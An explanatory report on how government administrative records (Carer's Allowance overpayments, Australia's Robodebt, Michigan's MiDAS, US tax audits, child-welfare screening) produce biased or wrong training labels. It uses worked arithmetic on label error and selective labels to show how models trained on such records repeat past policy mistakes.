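# Training models on administrative records that encode past policy mistakes

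## How a government record becomes training data

Government agencies use statistical models to help decide who receives a benefit, whom to investigate and which cases to handle first. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from pretrial release, child-welfare screening, benefit-fraud detection, homelessness services and the profiling of job seekers. Agencies often train these models on administrative records, the data they create while running a programme, such as applications, payments, refusals and the results of investigations.

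Administrative records already exist, so they cost little. They often go back years and cover every case the agency handled, whereas a survey covers only a sample. But agencies keep them to run programmes, so they contain what that work requires. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, healthcare systems have billing data readily available, so the models that pick patients for extra care predict future costs as a stand-in for medical need. A benefit office likewise records whom it refused, which is not the same as who was ineligible. If the office refused people wrongly, a model that fits its records well will repeat the mistake.

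### From a claim to a row

Carer's Allowance is a British benefit for people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after a disabled person. It is a useful example because *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) traced most of the path that a claim takes through the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). In 2025/26 the allowance was £83.30 a week, and a carer who earned more than £196 in a week, after tax and certain expenses, lost all of it. A hypothetical carer might alternate long and short weeks, bringing home £230 and then £150.

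A carer has to claim before there is any record of her. Some entitled carers don't claim because they have heard about other people's debts, so they leave no record. If she does apply, her circumstances have to fit the fields on a form. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* describes how Peru's household targeting system similarly turns social life into data. The British form had questions about earnings but no warning that DWP would keep assessing them after the award. Registration can also fail for administrative reasons. In *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem*, Maritim, Mbau and colleagues found that under-resourced community health workers and delays in biometric registration left people only partly enrolled in a Kenyan health programme for the very poor.

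DWP then also receives information about her pay through the tax authority, HMRC. Employers report each payment to HMRC, and DWP gets an alert when the figure passes the limit, but only if a member of staff remembered to turn on alerts for her case. Irregular payments cause problems. One health-service worker told the review that DWP counted a one-off £200 Covid bonus as earnings and reclaimed a month's allowance, about £300.

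Somebody also has to open the alert, and DWP processed only about half of the alerts between 2020/21 and 2023/24. A simple algorithm set the order using the type of alert and how often the carer was paid, but not how far her earnings exceeded the limit. The system deleted an unopened alert after 187 days unless a new one arrived for the same person.

If a caseworker does open it, he or she decides whether there was an overpayment. DWP investigated 50,000 cases in 2022–23 and detected or prevented an overpayment in about 12,600 of them. The regulations allow a caseworker to average fluctuating earnings, which would put this carer at £190, under the limit. The team handling the alerts did not routinely average earnings, so each £230 week counts as a breach. Staff enter the result in a computer system that dates from 1997 and has no link to DWP's other systems, so they have to copy information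 across by hand.

In the last step, an analyst exports one row per case, keeps some columns as inputs (pay frequency, earnings, age) and picks another, "overpaid", as the thing to predict. For Carer's Allowance this step is hypothetical, though DWP's own ranking algorithm came close. Its score was meant to measure how likely an alert was to change the award, so it estimated what the department would do. Sayce found no evidence that the HMRC earnings data were wrong, so the "overpaid" label can be wrong even when every number in the carer's row is correct.

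### What the model learns

Let $X$ be the features, the columns the model uses as inputs. Let $Y^*$ be the intended target, the fact the agency wanted to know (here, whether the carer was overpaid under the law), and let $Y$ be the recorded label, the outcome in the record. Let $S = 1$ if the agency recorded or checked the case and $S = 0$ if it did not.

In supervised learning, an algorithm goes through many rows of $X$ and $Y$ and adjusts the model's internal weights to shrink a penalty for every mismatch between prediction and label. Under the usual penalties, with enough rows and a flexible enough model, the prediction for a case with features $x$ settles at

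$$P(Y = 1 \mid X = x,\ S = 1),$$

the rate of the label among recorded cases that look like this one. The agency wanted $P(Y^* = 1 \mid X = x)$. The two can differ because $Y$ is not $Y^*$, and also because the cases with $S = 1$ are not typical.

A made-up example shows both difficulties. Suppose DWP checks 400 carers with alternating pay and records 300 as overpaid, when lawful averaging would leave 100. The model's estimate is 75%, but the true rate among those checked is 25%. Checking 40,000 such carers the same way would only make the 75% estimate more precise. Now add 600 similar carers whose alerts nobody opened, of whom 60 were truly overpaid. The true rate for the whole group is 160 in 1,000, or 16%. Researchers call this second difficulty selective labels. If the agency later retrains the model on decisions that the model influenced, $Y$ will partly record the model's own earlier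 output.

Ordinary testing does not catch this. Developers hold back some rows, often a fifth, and compare the model's predictions with the labels in those rows. But the held-back labels came from the same caseworkers applying the same guidance, so a prediction of 75% scores very well. *Predicting Poverty* (2025) similarly argues that tests of poverty models trained on surveys with missing incomes are sound only if the test sample is free of the bias.

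### The rule, the practice and the aim

A policy exists in at least three versions, and in Carer's Allowance all three differ. It is therefore too simple to treat "the law" as what the agency wanted, as this report has done so far.

Regulation 8(3) of a set of 1996 regulations on computing earnings lets a decision maker average fluctuating earnings over a recognisable cycle of work. If there is no such cycle, the decision maker may use five weeks, or another period if that gives a more accurate figure. But in 2020 DWP issued internal guidance that set such tight conditions for averaging that some staff told Sayce they had never had a case that qualified.

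The earnings limit serves as a rough check that the claimant has time for 35 hours of care, rather than as a means test. The theory is that someone who earns more may be working too much to provide that care. The check is very rough because £196 corresponds to 16 hours at the minimum wage and to fewer hours for anyone better paid. DWP also has the competing aim of letting carers keep some paid work.

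Three invented carers show how the versions come apart:

| Carer | Written rule | Practice under the 2020 guidance | Aim: 35 hours of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| £230 and £150 in alternate weeks; 40 hours of care | Entitled, if averaged | Overpaid in each £230 week | Met |
| £210 every week for eight hours' skilled work; 40 hours of care | Not entitled | Not entitled | Met |
| £150 every week; 20 hours of care | Not entitled | Paid, since no earnings alert arises | Not met |

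No two columns are the same. An analyst who wants to predict "eligibility" has to choose one of them as $Y^*$, but the database contains only the middle one.

The written rule doesn't always give a single answer either. Under it, a decision maker "may" average earnings, and in a 2003 appeal the commissioner held that there might be no necessarily right answer. A tribunal that sat during Sayce's review averaged one carer's earnings over a whole year and cancelled her debt. For cases like hers, $Y^*$ is better thought of as a range of defensible decisions than as a hidden fact.

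The government has since accepted that practice departed from law. According to DWP's *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled*, a press release of April 2026, guidance between April 2015 and September 2025 did not accurately reflect the legal position on averaging. That period begins five years before the guidance Sayce criticised. DWP is reviewing more than 200,000 cases and expects to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers. If the forecast holds, about one in eight of the reviewed cases carries a label that the department would now change. The review was still under way in October, when the minister Stephen Timms said in an answer published in UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026) that DWP already had all the information it needed in the vast majority of cases. Wrong outcomes were therefore recorded even though the government held most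 of the information needed for a lawful decision.

Over a long history, the rule itself can also change. Lanyon (2026) reports in *End to Carer's Allowance cliff edge announced in Autumn Budget 2026* that a taper will replace the all-or-nothing limit from 2030–31. After that, the older rows will describe a rule that no longer exists, even if staff applied it faithfully.

### Exclusion and inclusion error

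Two measures describe how far a programme's recipients differ from the people it should reach. Exclusion error is the share of people who should receive a benefit but do not. Inclusion error is the share of recipients who should not receive it. Gonzales Martinez and Cooray (2025), in *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning*, write them as

$$\text{exclusion error} = \frac{FN}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{inclusion error} = \frac{FP}{TP + FP},$$

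where $TP$ counts the poor households correctly classed as poor, $FN$ the poor households that the programme misses, and $FP$ the non-poor households that it takes in.

In a hypothetical district of 1,000 households, 250 are poor, and a programme has money for 200. It pays 140 poor households and 60 that are not poor. Its exclusion error is the share of poor households it misses, 110 of 250, or 44%. Its inclusion error is the share of paid households that are not poor, 60 of 200, or 30%.

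Part of the 44% comes from a shortage of places rather than bad selection. With 200 places for 250 poor households, even a perfect programme would miss 50 of them, an exclusion error of 20%. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a World Bank study, points out that some exclusion is inevitable under a fixed budget, and that every non-poor household removed from the list frees a place for a poor one. Both formulas also give every household equal weight, so missing a destitute family counts the same as missing one just under the poverty line. Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2023) object to the usual accuracy measures for this reason in *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries*.

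### Proxy means tests

Computing either error requires knowing who is poor, and in much of the world the government doesn't know. Most people there work informally and have no payslip or tax return. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and colleagues, 2021) explains that asking applicants directly helps little, because trustworthy income data are expensive to collect on that scale and applicants have a strong reason to understate what they earn.

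Agencies commonly use a proxy means test, which estimates a household's income or consumption from things an official can see or check, such as the roof, the toilet, the radio and the household head's schooling. Statisticians survey a sample of households in detail to measure what each consumes. They then fit a model, traditionally a linear regression, that predicts consumption from these traits, and the agency applies the resulting weights to all other households. Colombia's Sisbén registry, Pakistan's BISP income-support programme and Mexico's Progresa programme have all relied on such tests (Yamin 2025, *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*).

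Yamin cites an earlier study of nine African countries in which a basic test had an average inclusion error of about 37% and an average exclusion error of about 72%. Those averages imply that the test selected only about 44 households for every 100 that were poor. It missed poor households mainly because it classed so few households as poor.

This happens because a regression predicts roughly the average consumption of households with the same traits, so the poorest of them fall below their prediction and the richest above it. Kenya's health-insurance scheme, for example, charges informal workers 2.75% of an income predicted by a model. For *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026), Lighthouse Reports obtained the model's 43 variables and its training survey of about 17,000 households, rebuilt the regression and tested it on households they had held back. They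 found that it overestimated consumption for 80% of the poorest households. It placed 39% of the households in the poorest 40% above that group, and misplaced more than half of those in the poorest quarter. One elderly farmer who sometimes skips meals would pay over two and a half times the proper premium, partly because he owns a radio and has a covered toilet.

These figures come from a reconstruction, and the real system may include adjustments that the health authority did not disclose. Still, a consultancy that the authority hired had warned, just before the 2024 launch, that the model was inequitable for low-income households. (Readers who compare studies should check the denominators. Lighthouse Reports defines inclusion error as the share of non-poor households classed as poor. In the district above that would be 60/750, or 8%, for the same programme that scored 30%.)

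Better models help somewhat. Gonzales Martinez and Cooray cut exclusion error in Indonesian data from 28% to 20% by modelling how poverty clusters in neighbouring districts. Yamin's review of the literature finds that the gains from machine learning are often modest, and he gets larger gains by changing how the predictions are used. In his simulations, a rule that accounted for the uncertainty of each estimate reached about 1.8 times as many poor people as the standard rule, with the same predictions and budget ceiling.

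Errors can be far worse in a running programme than in a model test, because small budgets and failed enrolment also exclude people. Research published by Church of Sweden found that Guatemala's Mi Bono Seguro, which used a proxy means test, missed 96% of its intended recipients. A Rwandan scheme in which communities chose the recipients missed 97%, while Brazil's Bolsa Família, which used a simple means test, missed 44%. Exclusion errors remain high in Latin America, according to AIR (2026), a research institute.

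One advantage of a proxy means test over a model trained on past benefit decisions is that its label is a survey measurement rather than a decision about the household's entitlement. But Gazeaud, in *A very poor means test?*, points to evidence that surveys tend to overstate the consumption of poor households and understate that of rich ones, and he argues that published figures may therefore overstate the method's accuracy. The advantage also disappears once officials enter the predicted score in a registry such as Colombia's Sisbén. "Classified as poor" then becomes another administrative record, and an analyst who trains the next model on that column is again predicting an institution's decision.

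## Labels that record a decision instead of a fact

A benefit office eventually has to refuse a claimant who doesn't send in her payslips. Its database then records "refused" whether she earned too much or never saw the letter asking for them. An analyst who later needs a label for ineligibility will probably use that column, because the office has no better one. Analysts also use debt notices as labels for overpayment, and overpayments as labels for fraud. The amount of distortion in a model trained on these labels depends on how often the office was wrong and which claimants it was wrong about.

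### The arithmetic of wrong labels

Consider a group of claimants with the same features $x$, and suppose the agency has checked all of them, which leaves selective labels aside for now. Let $p$ be the share whom the agency truly overpaid. Let $a$ be the wrongful-finding rate, the share of correctly paid people whom it records as overpaid. Let $b$ be the missed-case rate, the share of overpaid people whom it records as correctly paid. With $Y^*$ for the truth and $Y$ for the recorded label,

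$$p = P(Y^*=1 \mid x), \quad a = P(Y=1 \mid Y^*=0,\, x), \quad b = P(Y=0 \mid Y^*=1,\, x).$$

A claimant can end up with the label "overpaid" in two ways. The agency may have overpaid her and noticed, which accounts for a share $(1-b)p$ of the group. Or it may have paid her correctly and then made a wrongful finding, which accounts for $a(1-p)$. Nobody falls into both, so the recorded rate is the sum:

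$$P(Y=1 \mid x) = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p).$$

Now take two invented groups, salaried claimants and casual workers. In each, 10% were truly overpaid, and the agency misses 20% of those cases. Salaried pay is easy to check, so caseworkers wrongly accuse only 2% of the correctly paid people in that group. With casual workers they get muddled and accuse 12%. The recorded rates are

$$0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.02 \times 0.90 = 9.8\%, \qquad 0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.12 \times 0.90 = 18.8\%.$$

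A model trained on these records will rate casual workers as nearly twice as risky, although the true risk is the same. Out of 1,000 casual workers, 188 carry the label and 108 of those owe nothing. Deleting the column for type of work won't help much if the model still has pay frequency or the number of employers, since it can recover the pattern from those.

An analyst can't detect the problem from the database alone. The recorded rate would also be 18.8% if 21.5% of casual workers had truly been overpaid and caseworkers had been as careful with them as with everyone else. One recorded number can't determine three unknowns, so the analyst needs evidence besides the recorded labels, such as a sample of old cases that experts decide again from scratch.

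Errors that have nothing to do with a person's group or features are less harmful. To see why, rearrange the formula:

$$P(Y=1 \mid x) = a + (1-a-b)\,p.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for everyone, the recorded rate rises linearly with the true rate as long as $a+b$ is less than 1, so people with a higher true risk still have a higher recorded risk. With $a$ at 2% and $b$ at 20%, true rates of 10% and 30% become recorded rates of 9.8% and 25.4%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 15.6, so the analyst needs more data to detect it, but the order is right, and anyone who knows $a$ and $b$ can solve for $p$. When $a$ differs between groups, the order can reverse. Salaried claimants with a true rate of 20% would have a recorded rate of 17.6%, while casual workers with a true rate of 10% would have a recorded rate of 18.8%.

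(Uniform errors aren't harmless, though, especially when the outcome is rare. Suppose 1% of claimants commit fraud, and the agency catches 80% of them and wrongly accuses 5% of everybody else. Then 5.75% of claimants carry the label "fraud", and about 86% of those are innocent. A model could still rank people sensibly, but its scores would be far too high as estimates of the chance of fraud.)

### Robodebt

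In real programmes, the wrongful-finding rate usually depends on people's circumstances, because caseworkers and computer systems follow rules that fit some circumstances better than others. Robodebt, which Australia's government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits, is an extreme case. It used a fixed rule rather than a trained model, but it produced hundreds of thousands of records of the kind an agency might train a fraud model on.

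The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on the conduct of six people involved in the scheme, describes the method. The agency took a recipient's annual pay from tax-office data and averaged it over the fortnights of the year. It compared this average with the earnings she had reported for each fortnight she received benefit. If the average was higher, the agency invited her to show that she had not under-reported. If she couldn't, it demanded repayment.

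Suppose someone earns A$26,000 between July and December, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and claims benefit from January to June. The Australian tax year starts in July, so all of this falls within one year. She truthfully reports no earnings in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit. But A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000, so the system attributes A$1,000 of undeclared income to each of those fortnights, or A$13,000 in total. To turn that into a debt, assume a simplified income test in which the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The system would then claim back A$450 for each fortnight, A$5,850 altogether, from someone who owes nothing. (Where an employer had given the dates of a job, the averaging could run over those dates instead. That fixes this example but not the case of a worker whose hours vary within the job.)

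Deanna Amato, whose 2019 test case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, had almost exactly this history. She worked full-time for the first half of the tax year, then stopped to study while receiving a student benefit.

Her circumstances were normal for the people in the scheme. The social-policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed departmental records for the Royal Commission that later investigated Robodebt, and described the results in an article on the tax-policy site Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with any income, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income across the year, compared with around 5% of those on unemployment and student benefits and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. Of those whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their average by more than A$200 a fortnight. Many people also received benefits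 for only part of the year. About 783,000 people were on the main unemployment benefit at the start of 2015–16, and another 500,000 joined during the year.

Some Robodebt labels were correct. Services Australia's staff guidance, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, states that the agency averaged income when there were unexplained differences between reported income and tax data, so a recipient who could explain the difference might avoid averaging. But because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, a person's chance of a false debt depended partly on whether they still had payslips from years earlier or could get them from a former employer. A model trained on these debts would learn to associate overpayment with irregular work and with features that correlate with losing paperwork, such as frequent changes of address.

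British staff created false Carer's Allowance overpayments by failing to average earnings, whereas Australian law required the agency to consider what a person had earned in the fortnight concerned. The same calculation on the same payslips can therefore give a correct label in one country and a false one in the other. An analyst has to read the law to tell which label is correct, and even that may not be enough while the law is in dispute. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with Australian social security legislation. Yet in April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the Australian system complied with the law, and an analyst working in 2018 could have cited that conclusion to support the labels. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. The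 Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful, and the government later cancelled every debt that relied on it.

The totals depend on which stage of the process one counts. *The Shakedown State* (2022), an essay from the US privacy organisation EPIC, says that nearly a million people received automated notices. Mortgage Business puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people, and The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. "Notice sent", "debt raised" and "money recovered" would be three different columns in a database, and an analyst could plausibly use any of them as the label for overpayment. The export date also matters, because a row that showed a debt in 2018 might show a cancelled debt in 2021, or the same debt with a refund recorded in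 another table.

The government is still paying compensation. In June 2026 a court approved A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, bringing the government's total cost above A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for independent experts to examine. Anyone who inherits the data would need this information too, because a column headed "debt" doesn't show that the debts were calculated by dividing annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income.

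### From a missing reply to a finding of fraud

Robodebt treated a failure to disprove a debt as proof of one. Michigan's unemployment agency went further and recorded such failures as fraud. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, describes how MiDAS, a computer system the agency introduced in 2013, averaged a claimant's earnings over each quarter and so attributed income to weeks in which she hadn't worked. When this produced a discrepancy, the system posted a questionnaire to her online account and gave her ten days to answer. It searched back six years, so many of the people it flagged had long since stopped claiming benefits and had no reason to log in, and the agency didn't write, email or phone to tell them about the questionnaire. If a claimant didn't answer, the system automatically determined that she had committed fraud.

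Between October 2013 and August 2015 the agency accused more than 40,000 people in this way and demanded up to four times the original benefit. A later review of more than 22,000 of the findings concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. Fraud requires intent, and some people in those cases may have received too much money through an honest mistake, so the label "overpaid" would have been wrong less often than the label "fraud" that the system recorded. It is unclear from the review how much less often.

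A record can also reflect suspicion without any finding of fraud. According to EPIC, California's unemployment agency hired a company in December 2020 to screen 10 million claims. The company's software flagged 1.1 million as suspicious, and the agency stopped payment on all of them. A team appointed by the governor found that at least 600,000 of the flagged claims were legitimate. If an analyst used "payment stopped" as a label for fraud, it would be wrong in at least about 55% of cases. If all 10 million claims had been legitimate, 600,000 false flags would be an error rate of only 6%. Because most claimants are honest, a modest error rate among them can produce more false labels than true ones.

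Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, requires states to check periodically that members still qualify. When a state can't confirm this from data it already has, it sends the person a form. If the form doesn't come back, the state ends their coverage, which officials call a procedural termination. States paused removals during the pandemic and resumed them in 2023. In little over a year, they removed more than 20 million people, most of them for procedural reasons and not because the state had found them ineligible.

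Some of those people had found jobs with insurance and ignored the form because they no longer needed Medicaid. Others had moved, didn't understand the letter, or sent the form to an office that didn't process it in time. A model that predicts "coverage ended" treats all of them alike, so it will partly predict who has trouble with mail and paperwork. An agency that took its output as a forecast of ineligibility would run extra checks on those people, and so send them more forms.

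If the database has a reason code, the analyst can separate procedural closures from findings of ineligibility. But dropping the procedural closures isn't safe, because it leaves only people who managed to complete the process and so replaces wrong labels with missing ones. New applications are better evidence. If someone reapplies a month after a procedural closure and the state approves her, she was probably eligible when her case was closed, although her income may have changed since then. There is no such evidence for people who never reapply.

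### Tax audits and the choice of what to look for

Even an accurate label can lead a model to select the wrong people if the agency chose to record or pursue one kind of error and not another. The best evidence of this comes from US tax audits.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 or so audits that followed. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. Call this probability $q_i$, and let $A_i$ be 1 if the IRS audited return $i$ and 0 if it didn't. They then estimated the racial gap in audit rates in two ways. The first is a difference between weighted averages,

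$$\hat D_{p} = \frac{\sum_i q_i A_i}{\sum_i q_i} - \frac{\sum_i (1-q_i) A_i}{\sum_i (1-q_i)},$$

in which a taxpayer with $q_i = 0.7$ counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. The second is the slope from a regression of $A_i$ on $q_i$.

Neither estimate is exactly right. The weighted average is too low if, among people with the same $q$, Black taxpayers face more audits than others. The regression slope is too high if, among people of the same race, those with a higher $q$ face more audits. If both conditions hold, the true value lies between the two estimates. The researchers checked the conditions on about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter records, which list race. Both conditions held for taxpayers as a whole and for the low earners discussed below.

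Black taxpayers were audited at a rate 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than other taxpayers, which made them 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited. The overall audit rate was about half a per cent. Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a refundable credit for low- and middle-income workers that depends heavily on how many children they have. Within this group, the IRS audited Black claimants 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as other claimants, although the selection is largely automated and race isn't an input.

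Black claimants underreported more tax on average, but this does not fully explain the gap in audit rates. When Elzayn and colleagues compared people who had underreported similar amounts, Black claimants still faced more audits at every level. To find out why, the researchers needed to know what the IRS would have found on returns it didn't audit, which is the problem of selective labels. To avoid this problem, they used nearly 72,000 audits from a research programme in which the IRS picks returns at random and examines them almost line by line. They treated the EITC returns in this sample as the whole population and simulated different ways of choosing 1.45% of them, the actual audit rate for EITC claimants. Some simulations ranked returns by the true error, which no agency could know in advance, and others by the prediction of a model trained on the random audits. The table gives audit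 rates from the lower of the two estimates of the racial gap.

| How the IRS chooses returns | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, true amounts | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest total underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest total underreported tax, true amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% |

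The disparity reverses when the aim changes from finding overclaimed refundable credits to finding underreported tax of every kind. Government documents describe the main EITC audit programme as a search for people who don't meet the rules for refundable credits, and the simulation of that aim comes close to what the IRS did. This evidence is indirect because the IRS's algorithm is confidential, but the match is hard to explain otherwise.

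Different people make the two kinds of error. Overclaimed credits mostly involve children. In the simulation that ranked returns by true overclaims, 80% of the selected returns claimed a child who didn't qualify, compared with 27% when the ranking used total underreporting. Such mistakes are more common on Black claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that lower marriage rates contribute, since the rules can prevent people from claiming a live-in partner's child even if they help support that child. The largest amounts of unpaid tax come from people with business income who hide so much of it that they appear poor enough for the credit. These people are disproportionately non-Black. Because a credit has a maximum value, a system that counts only overclaimed credits gives them a low priority however much income they hide.

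The disparity depended on which errors counted. The researchers also tested, for overclaimed credits, whether it depended on the model predicting the chance of finding an error or the error's size in dollars, and found no evidence that it did.

The high audit rate for EITC claimants dates from a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration accepted tougher enforcement and House Republicans agreed to preserve the credit's funding. The IRS also has an administrative reason to keep focusing on credits, because auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. If the IRS switched from selecting returns by predicted overclaims to selecting them by predicted total underreporting, business returns would go from 3% to 93% of the audits. By the paper's figures, the average audit would cost roughly $310 more and detect about $4,200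 more in underreported tax, before appeals and uncollected debts. The switch therefore looks worthwhile on revenue grounds, though with a fixed number of skilled examiners the IRS would have to do fewer audits at first.

The choice of target accounts for only part of the gap. Ranking by true overclaims gives a difference of about 1.1 percentage points between Black and non-Black claimants, while the actual difference is nearly 2. Part of the rest seems to come from weaker data. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a child belongs on a return, and the certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack the father's details, so a father's legitimate claim can look suspicious.

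Missing replies are a problem here too. The IRS conducts 94% of its EITC audits by mail, and it generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer doesn't respond. Elzayn and colleagues note that not responding doesn't necessarily mean a taxpayer was ineligible, and that it is more common among Black taxpayers. The formula's $a$ would then tend to be higher for Black taxpayers in ordinary audit records. A model trained on those records could reproduce the disparity even if the IRS changed its aim.

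### Health costs as a measure of need

The tax study belongs to a line of research that owes a lot to a 2019 paper in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. They examined a widely used US algorithm that picks patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. The algorithm favoured white patients over Black patients because it used cost in place of need, as Baumann (2025) summarises the finding in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*.

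The cost figures were correct and the model predicted them well. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. If "high cost" is the label for "high need", a patient who needs care but doesn't get it is a missed case, and the missed-case rate $b$ was higher for Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients picked for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

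They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and by their measure the bias fell by 84%. This is encouraging because the repair required a different label, not a new kind of model. It worked because the health systems also held diagnoses and test results, which reflect need more closely than bills do. But a patient who never sees a doctor has no diagnosis either, and few benefit agencies have a second measurement of comparable quality.

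### Removal as a measure of danger

A better label is harder to identify in child protection. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in 2016 to help staff decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. It predicts whether the county will remove the child from home within two years.

Removal is a decision by the county, but the staff want to know whether the child is in danger. An agency may remove a child who could have stayed safely at home with some help, and it may never learn of another who is being hurt. How often each happens depends on the caseworker, the judge, the family's lawyer, whether a grandmother lives nearby and how many foster places are free. If the county adopted a policy of keeping more families together, removals would fall without any child becoming safer, and a model trained on the older years would then predict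 too many removals.

Parents who rely on public clinics, benefits and drug treatment meet many officials who may report them, and the county holds more data about them. Parents with money can get the same help privately. The same level of danger can therefore lead to removal more often in poor families, which would lower $b$ for them, and closer scrutiny may also raise $a$.

Even if every removal decision were correct, removals would not be a record of harm. Removal is meant to prevent harm, so if the decision was right, the harm never occurs and nobody can observe it. The intended target is what would have happened if the child had stayed, and no record can contain that outcome for a child who was removed.

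There are reasonable arguments for using removal anyway. Abuse itself goes largely unrecorded, and the obvious alternative, a new report to the hotline, may reflect only a neighbour's hostility. Removal is rare and serious, and a court has to review it. The tool's developers also compared its scores with hospital records and found that children with high scores had more injuries. The hospital made those records independently of the county's decisions, so the comparison is evidence that the scores carry information about danger. It doesn't establish that two families with the same score are equally dangerous, which matters if officials have watched one of them more closely for years. Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model had a related weakness, since its label depended on investigators' judgement, but officials there could at least go back to the files and check whether the judgement was sound.

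## People the records leave out

A wrong label belongs to someone whose case the agency examined, but most agencies examine only a small share of their cases and never hear from some of the people a programme is meant for. These gaps can distort a model even if every label in the database is correct. To see how, we can assume for now that an agency reaches the right answer in every case it checks.

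### Learning from the checked cases

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant will miss his hearing only if the judge releases him, so the records have no outcome for the defendants the judge worried about most, who stayed in jail. Benefit fraud records have the opposite gap, because the office knows the truth about people it suspected but not about people it trusted. Child-protection hotlines have the same gap, because the agency sees an outcome only if a worker decides to take the report further (*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, 2021). *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples from policing, hiring and financial auditing.

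Whether the missing outcomes matter depends on how the agency chose its cases. With $p$ again the true overpayment rate and $S=1$ marking a checked case, let $c_1$ be the chance that it checks someone it overpaid, and $c_0$ the chance that it checks someone it paid correctly:

$$c_1 = P(S=1 \mid Y^*=1,\,x), \qquad c_0 = P(S=1 \mid Y^*=0,\,x).$$

By Bayes' rule, a model trained only on checked cases settles at

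$$P(Y^*=1 \mid x,\,S=1) = \frac{c_1\,p}{c_1\,p + c_0\,(1-p)}.$$

Unless $p$ is 0 or 1, this equals $p$ only when $c_1 = c_0$, meaning that among people who look the same in the data, the agency is equally likely to check those it overpaid and those it paid correctly. The condition fails if an officer opens a file because of something she heard on the phone and didn't record. If she had recorded it, it could have been part of $x$, and the condition might have held.

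Good investigators violate this condition on purpose, because their job is to make $c_1$ much larger than $c_0$. The better they do this, the less their case files resemble the population.

In an invented example, two groups of 5,000 claimants both have a true error rate of 10%. The office checks a random 10% of group A and a random 30% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 5,000 | 5,000 |
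| Truly in error | 500 | 500 |
| Checked | 500 | 1,500 |
| Errors found | 50 | 150 |
| Error rate if unchecked cases count as clean | 1% | 3% |
| Error rate among checked cases | 10% | 10% |

The "count as clean" row shows what happens when an analyst exports a column called "error found" and reads every blank as a zero. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes such a label as a product, $Y = S\,Y^*$, which is zero whenever nobody checked. A model trained on this label would rate group B as three times as risky as group A, although the groups differ only in how often the office checked them. It would also treat 800 people with errors as examples of honest claims.

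Training on the checked cases alone removes the gap here, but only because the office chose at random within each group. If the office instead checked people in group A only after a tip-off, and the tip-offs were good, the same 500 checks might find 200 errors. The error rates among checked cases would then be 40% in group A and 10% in the other group, making group A look four times as risky. Counting unchecked cases as clean would give 4% and 3%, which happens to be closer to the truth. An analyst who doesn't know how the office picked its cases can't tell which method to use.

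The agency must also have checked some people of every kind, a requirement the 2026 paper calls overlap. If it never checks pensioners, the records hold no outcome for any pensioner, and the model has to extrapolate from younger people. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that the standard statistical corrections for skewed samples often don't work for selective labels, even if the analyst can see everything that influenced the selection.

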